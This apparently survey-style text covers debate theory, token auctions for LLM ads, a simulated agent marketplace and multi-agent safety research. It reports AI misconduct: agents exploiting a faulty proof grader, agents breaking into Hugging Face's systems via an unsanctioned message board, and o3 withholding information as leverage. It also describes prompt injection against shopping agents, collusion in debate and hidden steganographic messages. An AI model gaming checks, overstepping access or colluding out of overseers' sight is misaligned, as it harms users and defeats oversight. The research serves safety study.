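The theorems show that debate rewards the right behavior, but not that a model will learn it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues described one way training might fail. Both debaters could learn to be honest and then, with no lies to practice on, forget how to spot them. One debater could then go back to lying and win for a while. Learners in matching pennies cycle between strategies in a similar way. Munos and colleagues proved that training can avoid such cycles, but their proof doesn't cover language models.

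Coming close to equilibrium may not be enough to ensure correct answers. The prover-estimator result uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator gives the best reply. Suppose an argument has five levels and a ρ of 4, and developers want correct answers more than 95% of the time. The theorem then requires that neither player could gain more than about 2.4 millionths by changing strategy, in a game where the last round alone can be worth up to 1. Ordinary training is too noisy to detect gains that small. A looser limit may be enough, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

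Some of the theory's guarantees hold even when the debaters are not at equilibrium. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest strategy wins against any opponent. The newer protocol gives a similar guarantee to an honest prover with a stable argument. So a model that actually follows the honest strategy has this protection even if its opponent was trained badly. The danger is that training produces a dishonest debater and an opponent too weak to expose it.

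Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking for success by looking at the prover's average payoff, which falls below a known threshold if the prover can't support its answers. But a prover facing a poor estimator can earn a high payoff with wrong answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but it relies on a procedure that nobody can run, because each step needs the correct answers. Developers could train new models to lie to the system and see whether any succeed, as Meta's researchers did when they trained programs to exploit their Diplomacy agent. If none did, that would be evidence of honesty but not proof, since a model that lies better might exist.

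*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) argues that much of the earlier theoretical work studies games invented for a proof or for training, rather than the game that a debate between superintelligent agents would create. A model that debates honestly in training might also behave differently afterwards. Irving and colleagues said from the start that debate would need to be combined with other methods to address that problem.

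Equilibrium analysis is more conclusive when it finds a fault than when it finds none. If lying is rewarded at equilibrium, as it can be in recursive debate with obfuscated arguments, then better training makes the models better liars. An experiment with weak debaters could easily miss this, because they may not yet have learned to lie this way.

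## Auctions and markets for language models and agents, from 2023

Auction theorists at Google and Microsoft had spent years designing ad auctions, and from 2023 they applied the same skills to language models. Google's researchers studied how several companies could pay to influence one piece of generated text. Microsoft's researchers built a simulated market in which AI agents shop on behalf of customers.

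The Google work began with *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023). Four of its five authors worked at Google Research, and the fifth, Haifeng Xu, was visiting from the University of Chicago. Vahab Mirrokni had helped run Google's 2009 workshop on advertising markets.

### Bidding for the next word

Suppose somebody searches for holidays in Hawaii, and an airline and a hotel both want the only ad space on the page. In an ordinary auction, the higher bidder gets it. A language model could instead write a single ad that mentions both, with each company's prominence depending on the bids.

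In the token auction, each advertiser supplies a language model and one bid. The auction builds the text a token at a time. At each step it collects every model's probabilities for the next token, combines them, draws a token at random from the result and adds it to the shared text. The simplest way to combine them is an average weighted by the bids:

q(t) = Σ bᵢ pᵢ(t) / Σ bᵢ

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability that advertiser i's model gives to token t, and bᵢ is that advertiser's bid.

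Suppose the next word is either "Fly" or "Stay". Alpha Airlines' model gives "Fly" a probability of 80%, and Beta Resort's gives it 20%. If both bid 2 cents, "Fly" is chosen half the time. If Alpha bids 6 cents and Beta still bids 2, the chance rises to (6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2)/8, or 65%.

Dütting and colleagues assume only that an advertiser can rank some probability distributions over words, because there are far too many possible texts to ask advertisers what each is worth, and language models produce probabilities rather than values. An advertiser prefers one distribution to another if every word's probability is at least as close to the probability its own model gives, and on the same side of it. If its model splits two words 60–40, it prefers 70–30 to 80–20. The rule doesn't determine whether it prefers 50–50 to 80–20, because they are on opposite sides of 60–40.

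A rule for combining the models is monotone if raising a bid always gives the advertiser a mixture it likes at least as much. Dütting and colleagues require that an advertiser pay more exactly when it gets a better mixture. They also require that if one bid gets the advertiser a better mixture than another bid would against some set of rival bids, it never gets a worse one against any other set. They prove that any auction meeting both requirements is equivalent to one with a monotone rule, once the bids are relabelled.

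The weighted average is monotone, but a second rule, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities, is not. Suppose one advertiser's model gives three words probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the other's gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. With equal bids, this rule produces the first word 56% of the time. An advertiser that raises its bid from zero to match its rival's therefore moves the first word's probability away from the 50% that both want.

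The second rule still has a natural justification, because it picks the mixture with the smallest total Kullback-Leibler divergence from the advertisers' models, weighted by their bids. Meta's Diplomacy planner used the same measure to stay close to human play.

### Paying only for a changed word

The token auction charges an advertiser the lowest bid that would still have changed the word, much as a second-price auction for one item charges the winner the lowest bid that would still have won.

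To work this out, the auction draws a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "Stay" if the probability of "Stay" is above that number and "Fly" otherwise. With Beta's bid fixed at 2 cents, the probability of "Stay" is 80% if Alpha bids nothing and 50% if Alpha bids 2 cents.

| Random number | Word if Alpha bids 0 | Word if Alpha bids 2 cents | Alpha pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Stay | Stay | 0 |
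| 0.6 | Stay | Fly | 1 cent |
| 0.9 | Fly | Fly | 0 |

In the middle row, Alpha pays 1 cent because a bid of 1 cent lowers the probability of "Stay" to 60%, just enough to change the word. Over all possible random numbers, Alpha's average payment is

z(b) = ∫₀ᵇ [Q(b) − Q(x)] dx,

where b is Alpha's bid and Q(x) is the probability of "Fly" if it bids x. With more than two words, Q covers all the words that Alpha's model favours more than the text would without its bid. In the example the payment comes to about 0.23 cents. An advertiser can see that it pays only when its bid improved the text.

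The theory assumes that advertisers may bid strategically but that their models reflect their true preferences. Dütting and colleagues think an advertiser would find it hard to steer a whole text by tampering with the probabilities of single tokens. In this example, however, exaggerating would save Alpha money. If its model gave "Fly" a probability of 100%, a 2-cent bid would raise the chance of "Fly" to 60%, at an average cost of 0.31 cents. With its honest model, Alpha would have to bid 4 cents to reach 60% and would pay 0.52 cents on average. An advertiser might be able to exaggerate just by using a pushier prompt, without tampering with individual probabilities.

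### The Hawaii advertisements

Dütting and colleagues tested both rules on a modified version of Google's Bard chatbot, using one model with a different prompt for each advertiser. Under the weighted average, the text named only the airline, Alpha, when Alpha's share of the bids was 100%, both companies when it was between 40% and 75%, and only the resort when it was 25%. Under the logarithmic rule, the text named both companies only when Alpha's share was 45% or 50%.

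Dütting and colleagues also tested the auction with two competing hotels, Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort. It mostly picked one or the other, but when the bids were nearly equal, the weighted average mixed up their names, producing text about a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel". The researchers expect further training to fix this.

A more serious fault for readers is that the advertisements promised a week at the resort for $1,000, a fourth night free and 20% off flights, although the prompts contained no prices or offers. The researchers present the examples as a proof of concept and didn't measure the quality or accuracy of the texts.

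### Who the auction serves

The combining rules minimise the bidders' dissatisfaction, weighted by their bids. The reader has no bid and doesn't appear in the formula. Google's search auction at least used quality scores to account for what users were likely to click on.

Dütting and colleagues limit the auction to spaces set aside for commercial content, such as part of a chatbot's interface or the dialogue of a character in a video or game, where a reader might not recognise an advertisement. A footnote in the company's public summary, *Mechanism design for large language models* (Duetting and Zuo, 2025), says the examples are not announcements of changes to Google Ads. The summary also suggests a use outside advertising, in which models representing a company's stakeholders write a joint report.

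*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), by researchers at the University of Maryland and Google Research, examines whether advertisements could cover the cost of running language models and reduce what users pay. For each question, the system retrieves relevant advertisements and their bids from a database, and the model includes the winners in its answer. The auction considers relevance as well as bids, so the reader's interests have some influence on which advertisements win.

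Mirrokni and two of his co-authors, Renato Paes Leme and Song Zuo, also wrote a 2025 paper on position auctions in AI-generated content. Employees of Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall shopping sites wrote *LLM-Auction* (2025). Other researchers have released a dataset for detecting advertisements written by language models, according to *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025).

The auctions are meant to raise revenue. They also settle conflicts between agents with different owners, and the payment rule makes the price of influence predictable. But only the bidders need to accept the outcome, and the likely harm falls on readers who don't know that somebody paid for the wording. The theory doesn't help a supervisor judge whether the text is true.

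### Microsoft's simulated market

Microsoft researchers studied the customer's side of the transaction in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which describes a simulated market where language models act for both customers and businesses. All but one of its authors were at Microsoft, including the economist Markus Mobius and, as an adviser, Eric Horvitz.

Most shopping agents today act for one side and browse websites built for people. Some of the same researchers argued in an earlier paper, *The Agentic Economy*, that the larger change will come when both sides have agents that talk to each other. A restaurant may not list every combination of dishes on its website, and few people would phone thirty restaurants to ask, but an agent could message them all with little effort.

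In the main experiments, 100 customers dealt with 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The data were invented. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extra features, such as a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. A purchase went as follows:

1. The customer's agent searched and got back a list of businesses with short descriptions.
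2. It sent messages to some of them to ask about prices and features.
3. A business's agent replied, and could send a proposal with items and a price.
4. The customer's agent paid for a proposal.

The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. The value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas usually cost $11, the value is $22, so a customer who pays $10 gains $12 at the right restaurant and loses $10 at one without the live music they required. The market's measure of success is customer welfare, the sum of these gains and losses over all customers, whom the token auction leaves out.

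The models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the open model GPT-OSS-20b), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) and Alibaba (two small Qwen3 models). Bansal and colleagues compared them with simple rules that had perfect access to some of the facts. When the agents had to search by keyword, the commercial models did better than both choosing at random among restaurants with the right dishes and choosing the cheapest of these without knowing their features. When given the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result.

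### More choice, worse purchases

In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, customers did worse with every model as the list of search results grew, even though an agent can read a hundred results more easily than a person can. The table shows the approximate welfare Microsoft reported, where the best possible score was about 2,200.

| Model | 3 search results | 100 search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
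| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

*The paper reports a 44% fall for GPT-5, which would put its second figure nearer 1,100. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.*

Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini was the clearest exception, sending over a hundred messages per customer when given the longest list, but its customers still did worse. Bansal and colleagues suggest that more conversations fill a model's context with irrelevant detail and make a poor offer more likely to arrive early.

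Early offers matter because the agents tended to accept them. When three proposals arrived one after another, every model that completed purchases chose the first between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o always chose the first, while GPT-4.1, the least biased, chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time when hiring contractors. Bansal and colleagues describe replying first as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though for GPT-4.1 it was 4.5-fold.

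The test's percentages look like counts out of 15, so differences between models could easily be chance, but the preference for the first offer is too strong and widespread to be chance. In a related test of search position, the three businesses were identical. If they were identical here too, the agents lost nothing by taking the first offer. In that case, the result shows that they don't wait for other offers, but not that they would turn down a better one they had already seen.

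A business that knew about this habit would have reason to exploit it. Suppose a customer values a meal at $22. A restaurant that replies first and charges $20 makes the sale over one that replies second and charges $10, so the customer gains $2 instead of $12. Every restaurant's best response is to spend money on replying faster and worry less about price. Search advertisers made a similar investment in bidding robots. The simulated businesses didn't learn or change their prices, so this race is a prediction, not an observed result.

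### Fake awards and false instructions

The researchers also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some businesses claimed awards they hadn't won or invented satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive businesses used prompt injection, text written to look like an instruction to the model. One injection told customer agents to always choose a particular restaurant, and a stronger version falsely reported that health inspectors had closed a competitor and that the FBI was investigating the rest.

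Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically unaffected by the manipulation attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was vulnerable to the strong prompt injection in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and the smaller Qwen3 model, prompt injection redirected all payments to the manipulative business. GPT-OSS-20b and the Qwen3 model also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or fake reviews. The paper lists GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but a chart caption in Microsoft's public account describes it as much more vulnerable than Gemini.

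These results are the clearest safety contribution from either company's economists in this period. They measure how models behave, and they show that a model that is helpful to its own user can lose that user's money when it meets a hostile agent. Microsoft concluded that agents should assist people, not replace them, particularly when the stakes are high. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but the environment is public, so other researchers can test newer models in it.

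Bansal and colleagues describe Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses cryptographically signed mandates for purchases made by agents. Google developed it with over 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. A mandate can help establish that a user authorised a payment, but it wouldn't protect a user who authorised an agent to buy dinner if the agent simply accepted the first offer that arrived.

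### Contracts for hired agents

Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes, not conflicting incentives, because each agent was instructed to get its customer the best deal. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay someone whose effort can't be observed, deals with conflicting incentives. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), an academic survey partly funded by Google, distinguishes it from mechanism design, which usually tries to get people to report truthfully. The survey's examples include paying an AI agent.

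Suppose a buyer pays a provider for a task that is worth 30 cents if it succeeds. The provider can use a cheap model that costs 1 cent and succeeds 40% of the time, or a strong one that costs 5 cents and succeeds 80% of the time. The buyer can't see which model did the work. Under a flat fee, the provider uses the cheap model and keeps the difference, and the buyer gains at most 0.4 × 30 − 1 = 11 cents on average. If the buyer pays w only for success, the provider prefers the strong model when

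0.8w − 5 ≥ 0.4w − 1,

which means w must be at least 10. At 10 cents, the buyer gains 0.8 × (30 − 10) = 16 cents on average and the provider makes 3. The provider's 3 cents are the cost of not being able to see which model it used.

Paul Dütting of Google Research works on contract theory as well as auctions. *Compensation Design* (2026) cites three papers on contracts that he published with academic co-authors in 2026, two of them on contracts with several agents. In this literature an agent is anyone hired to act for someone else, so these papers aren't necessarily about AI. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, forecasts with high confidence that contract theory will become the main way to analyse delegation to AI systems by 2030, and with only medium confidence that it will be used in AI alignment practice.

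*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes a more direct case for using it in safety. The paper argues that scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve, may be an equilibrium response for agents that pursue their own objectives. If so, designers should look for rules that change the equilibrium. The paper's proposals include contracts that lead agents to reveal what they can do, audits triggered by unusual behavior, and reputation systems.

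Those rules only work on an agent that responds to them. Payment on success gives a company a reason to use its stronger model, but the 3 cents won't affect a language model's behavior unless it was trained to respond to such rewards. The contract also has the same weakness as preference training if the buyer can't check whether the answer is right.

*Agent Bazaar* (2026) instead changes the agents, training them with a reward for keeping the whole market healthy. It studies price wars that destroy a market and fraud by one seller posing as many. The paper argues that an agent that always offers the lowest price can be helpful to each customer and still contribute to a collapse. As with DeepMind's generous agents in the orchard games, the difficulty is that a seller that could earn more with an untrained agent has little reason to use a trained one. Rules that apply to every seller avoid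 that problem, but they require a market operator who wants them.

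## Multi-agent safety becomes a research programme, 2025–2026

When AI agents start a price war or learn to keep prices high together, there may be no single agent to blame. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published its plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, and the plan left out harms of this kind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, considered systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They described four kinds of risk:

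- **Misuse:** a user tells the system to do harm.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system does harm without knowing it.
- **Structural risks:** many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm.

The plan covers misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because these often need individual remedies, and a remedy may be a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't easily provide. They add that some of their techniques would still help with these risks. For example, if developers could align a model to any target, regulators could tell them which target to use.

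The plan still included debate. Its first defence against misalignment includes "amplified oversight", another name for scalable oversight, and Jonah Brown-Cohen, who had worked on the theory of debate, was a core contributor. The plan left out most research on how agents treat one another. That omission makes sense for agents that belong to rival companies, since no single developer sets the rules between them, but less sense when one laboratory runs all the agents and decides how they communicate.

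### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

Two months earlier, the Cooperative AI Foundation had published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long report on the risks that DeepMind's plan set aside. Seven of its 44 authors had DeepMind affiliations. The foundation had grown out of "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", but the new report focuses on what could go wrong, including agents cooperating in ways that nobody outside their group wants. It covers only risks that differ substantially from those a single system would pose.

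Hammond and colleagues classify failures by how far the agents' goals agree and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What people want | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Two cars swerve into each other while trying to avoid a crash |
| Conflict | Partly different | Cooperation | Fishing fleets exhaust a shared stock |
| Collusion | Partly or wholly opposed | Competition | Pricing programs keep prices high |

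They define conflict broadly, as any outcome of a mixed-motive game in which one player could do better without any other doing worse. The 2, 2 result in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players defect, counts as conflict even if neither is hostile.

To illustrate miscoordination, they trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on different driving customs. One learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. A third model described each traffic scene to them. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, and the trained copies failed in 31 of 40. Either custom works if both drivers follow it, so both are equilibria, and equilibrium play alone does not determine which one the drivers should choose.

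The researchers built the clash into the training, so the 77.5% failure rate doesn't indicate how often real systems would clash. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating, except where agents must decide in a split second or communication is impractical. They think more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse.

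The report also describes seven conditions that make these failures more likely:

- **Information asymmetries:** agents that know different things may deceive one another or fail to reach a deal.
- **Network effects:** a small change in a few agents, or in who is connected to whom, can change how the whole group behaves.
- **Selection pressures:** training and competition for customers may favour agents with bad dispositions.
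- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that keep adapting to one another can set off feedback loops.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents that can't make believable promises miss out on deals, and agents that can may also make believable threats.
- **Emergent agency:** a group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security:** attackers can use many agents at once, or divide a forbidden job among several models that each seem safe.

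Aligning each agent with its owner doesn't remove these conditions, since two owners may want different things. Collusion is also a problem for some safety methods. Hammond and colleagues point out that a growing number of proposals for supervising AI, including debate, involve several models. If two copies of a model found a way to take turns winning debates, neither would expose the other's mistakes, and the judge might not notice.

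### An economy of agents

In September 2025 another DeepMind group considered what happens when agents trade with one another on a large scale. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a sandbox economy, which may be designed or may emerge without a plan. The more permeable it is, the more it and the human economy affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast and permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless something changes. No company can prevent this alone, since permeability depends on what all of them do.

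The paper compares the danger with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. Those programs are far simpler than AI agents, but they already act faster than people can react. If personal assistants negotiated at that speed, people with better assistants could gain a little on each of thousands of deals. The paper cites early evidence that more capable assistants do negotiate better terms for their users.

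One proposed remedy comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each person's agent gets the same number of credits and uses them to bid for shared resources, such as computing time. The result is fair if it passes the envy test: nobody would swap their own purchases and leftover credits for somebody else's.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have 100 credits and their assistants are bidding for the last two rooms in a hotel. Alice values the beach room at 70 credits and the garden room at 20. Bob values them at 50 and 40. Alice gets the beach room for 40 credits and Bob gets the garden room for 10. Alice's room and remaining 60 credits are worth 130 to her, while Bob's room and remaining 90 credits would be worth 110 to her. Bob also values what he has at 130 and what Alice has at 110, so neither envies the other.

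If Alice's assistant is careless and pays 70 for the same room, she has 100 in all and would rather have Bob's 110. Tomašev and colleagues concede that equal budgets don't make up for unequal assistants. They also note that the auction leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want one to take part.

### General ability from narrow agents

In December 2025 some of the same researchers applied the idea of an agent economy to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system able to do any task that people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may first appear as a network of less general agents, which they call a patchwork AGI. Most safety methods assume instead that it will arrive as one model from one developer, who can test it before release.

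Their example is a financial report. One agent plans the work and asks a second to find company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse them, and the planner combines the results. None of these agents could produce the report alone. The researchers think such teams will spread because the best models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will use cheaper specialised agents instead. Common standards for connecting agents, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, make this easier.

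A developer can test a single new model, but a network of agents may become generally capable without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that none of their members can solve alone. Monitors could also look for clusters of agents that keep working together and exchange a lot of information.

Part of the argument is dated. According to the paper, most models couldn't reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, put one model at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). If a single model can do most of what a team of specialists can, the case for a patchwork AGI depends more on cost and on access to private tools and data. The safety proposals depend less on that case, since general systems from different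 companies would also have to deal with one another.

### Taxes, bonds and circuit breakers

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: rules for the market, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability law and insurance. They hope that if one layer fails, another will catch the problem, which works only if the layers don't tend to fail for the same reasons. The market rules are closest to mechanism design. They include:

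- taxes on activity that harms others, such as a high fee for adding data to a shared database that is 95% a repeat of what is already there;
- a tiny charge on each interaction, so that an agent can't flood others with offers for free;
- a deposit that an agent must put up before taking on high-stakes work, and loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently;
- circuit breakers that slow or stop trading when activity jumps;
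- an unforgeable identity for each agent, tied to a legal owner.

The taxes work like the fine that made cooperation the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma. The deposit depends on how accurately the overseer judges the work. Suppose an owner would gain $200 by letting an agent cut a corner, and the overseer catches one case in ten. Cheating loses the owner money on average only if the deposit is more than $2,000. If the overseer also wrongly condemns one honest job in a hundred, a deposit of that size costs an honest owner an average of $20 a job. When the overseer can't tell good work from bad, the deposit either fails to deter cheating or punishes honest owners, so the market still needs scalable oversight.

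Honest agents may be at a disadvantage, because safety checks take time and computing power, and a buyer who can't see whether an agent ran them will choose the cheaper agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more, but admit that the risk of a complex task is hard to estimate beforehand.

They want to keep the exact triggers for intervention secret, because an agent that knew 1,000 trades a minute would trip a circuit breaker could make 999. Game theorists use mixed strategies for a similar reason. An inspector who always checks the same thing is easy to evade, just as a player who always shows heads in matching pennies is easy to beat.

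The paper's boldest claim is that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can watch transactions between agents but can't easily see what happens inside a model. This is plausible for payments, which leave a record, but less convincing for conversation, because agents could hide messages in innocent-looking text. Hammond and colleagues list this technique, called steganography, among the ways that language models could collude. Agents could also exploit the slowness of the market's human checks by sending people more requests than they can read.

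Whoever runs the market would have a great deal of power, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that a company, or the patchwork AGI itself, might take control of it. The paper contains no formal model or experiment showing how agents would respond to the rules. Tomašev and colleagues describe many of the rules as not yet fully developed and ask other researchers to work on them.

### Ten million dollars

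On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* a call for proposals to fund this work, worth up to $10 million. Its partners were the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. DeepMind wrote that no laboratory could solve multi-agent safety alone, fourteen months after its plan had left structural risks out.

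The call has four priority areas:

- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic environments for experiments, such as the simulated market that Microsoft built in Magentic Marketplace.
- **The science of agent networks:** how group abilities emerge, how networks fail, and how to detect dangerous changes.
- **Agent infrastructure:** testing the systems that agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments.
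- **Oversight and control:** ways to monitor large numbers of deployed agents and limit the harm they do together.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes grants for projects lasting one or two years. Smaller grants are up to $300,000, and larger ones are between $300,000 and $1 million. The total would fund ten projects at $1 million each, or about 33 at $300,000. Companies can take part but can't lead a project, and applicants have to explain why commercial interests won't solve the problem they want to study. The call lists three inspirations: "Distributional AGI Safety", the Cooperative AI Foundation's risk report, and ARIA's plan for systems that let agents make contracts securely without intermediaries.

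Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders said they expected to tell applicants the results in autumn.

### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

The case for the research was mostly theoretical while those applications were being written. In September, six DeepMind researchers published an example from their own laboratory, which Constantin (2026) described for The Next Web in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*. The researchers had wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate on mathematics, not whether the agents would cheat.

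The researchers ran 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and gave them 71 unproved statements written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Each agent had its own mathematical personality and isolated workspace. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. Whenever a solution passed the automatic grader, the system added it to the library. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it, but the grader was the only actual safeguard.

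In the first hour the agents genuinely solved 37 of the 71 problems. Then one agent found a flaw that let a submission pass without proving the original statement. The method spread through the library, and 27 minutes later no problems were left. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter objected by auditing other agents' work, refusing to take part or filing complaints.

The library spread the exploit because the researchers had designed it to spread whatever passed the grader. Hammond and colleagues would call this a network effect. Testing the agents one at a time might have found one cheat, but it would have missed how fast a cheat spreads among them. All the agents ran on the same model, yet some cheated, some protested and most did neither, so testing one copy of a model may reveal little about what a hundred copies will do.

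DeepMind's paper is a case study of a single run, with one model and one flaw, and isn't presented as a benchmark. Another run might produce no cheats, or far more, so 14% isn't an estimate of how often Gemini agents cheat. The cheats also weren't independent, since later ones could be copied from the first. To learn which factors mattered, researchers would have to repeat the run without the library, with different models, or with a way for objectors to stop the grader.

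In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

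### Cooperation when the stakes are high

Academic researchers have meanwhile measured how models behave when their interests conflict. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from a public list of over 1,600 AI risks kept at MIT. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out the 604 that involved several parties acting strategically and matched them to six simple games. It then wrote a story for each match and discarded those that were unrealistic or didn't fit the game, leaving 1,535 stories. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice.

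Fifteen models each played both sides of every story. The researchers scored each model by how often its choices led to the highest total payoff for the two players.

| Game | Stories | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict (the same choice is best for everyone) | 28 | 100% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Battle of the sexes (the dinner game) | 141 | 47% |
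| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| All | 1,535 | 61% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. A model's general ability didn't predict its score. Scores also depended on how the game was presented. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered scores in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 points on average. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, models defected 91% of the time. A model's cooperation in a realistic story is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a table of prices from another program.

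Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is what a model should do if it cares only about its own side, though Cobben and colleagues class the other 39% of results as failures. A minister who took Claude's advice and cooperated, while a rival took Grok's and defected, would get the worst result available. The main scores don't show this because each model plays against itself. When different models played each other, scores fell by six points on average, and the most cooperative models lost most. The score also counts only the two players, so two shops that fixed prices would score well.

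The researchers then told six of the models that one of five institutions was in place: an exchange of messages, a binding contract, penalties for breaking an agreement, payments between the players, or a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. All five raised the average score, by between 3 points for contracts and 31 for the mediator.

The mediator puts correlated equilibrium into practice, as a traffic light does at a crossing. In theory, though, no recommendation can produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A 31-point gain took the models' average from 62% to 93%. Even if they got every other game right, they would have had to cooperate in about 78% of the prisoner's dilemmas to reach that average, so they were apparently following advice against their own side's interest. That is encouraging if agents keep doing it, but an agent trained to win for its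 owner might learn to ignore the mediator.

In Chicken, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Messages raised crashes from 6% of games to 26%, and contracts raised them to 38%. Once a model learned that the other driver would swerve, it often drove straight on, which is the best response. Commitment that helps in one game can do serious harm in another, so a designer needs to know which game the agents are in.

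The benchmark has other weaknesses. A language model wrote and filtered the stories, and people checked the type of game in only 30 of them. The institutions were sentences added to a prompt, and nothing enforced them. The benchmark comes from universities and research institutes, but its backers include the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

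### When helping is free

Conflicting interests can't explain every failure. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests agents whose interests don't conflict. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds, all instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Each starts with some of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks. Each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. Agents can ask for pieces and send them without penalty, and a sender keeps its own copy. Asking, receiving and submitting takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks over the game. A simple program that always shares finished 204.

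To find out why models fell short, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. In one version the system sent out every request, and the model only had to share. In another the system answered every request, and the model only had to ask and submit.

| Model | Model does everything | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
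| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

*Tasks completed, as a percentage of the 204 that the simple program finished.*

OpenAI's o3 could do the tasks almost perfectly when it received the information it needed, but it didn't share its own information. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. It called one piece "a great bargaining chip", though the game had no bargaining. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Claude Sonnet 4 wrote such notes.

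Across eight models, the correlation between general ability and performance was 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models, so the data don't show that abler models cooperate less, as the paper's title suggests they do. The comparison that fits the title is between o3 and the smaller o3-mini. Automating requests should have made the game easier, but it cut o3-mini's result from 50% to 17%. Yadav and colleagues take the low figure as direct evidence of withholding. Other possible explanations are that the model coped badly with a flood of unexpected requests, or that it shared more readily when it could ask for something in return.

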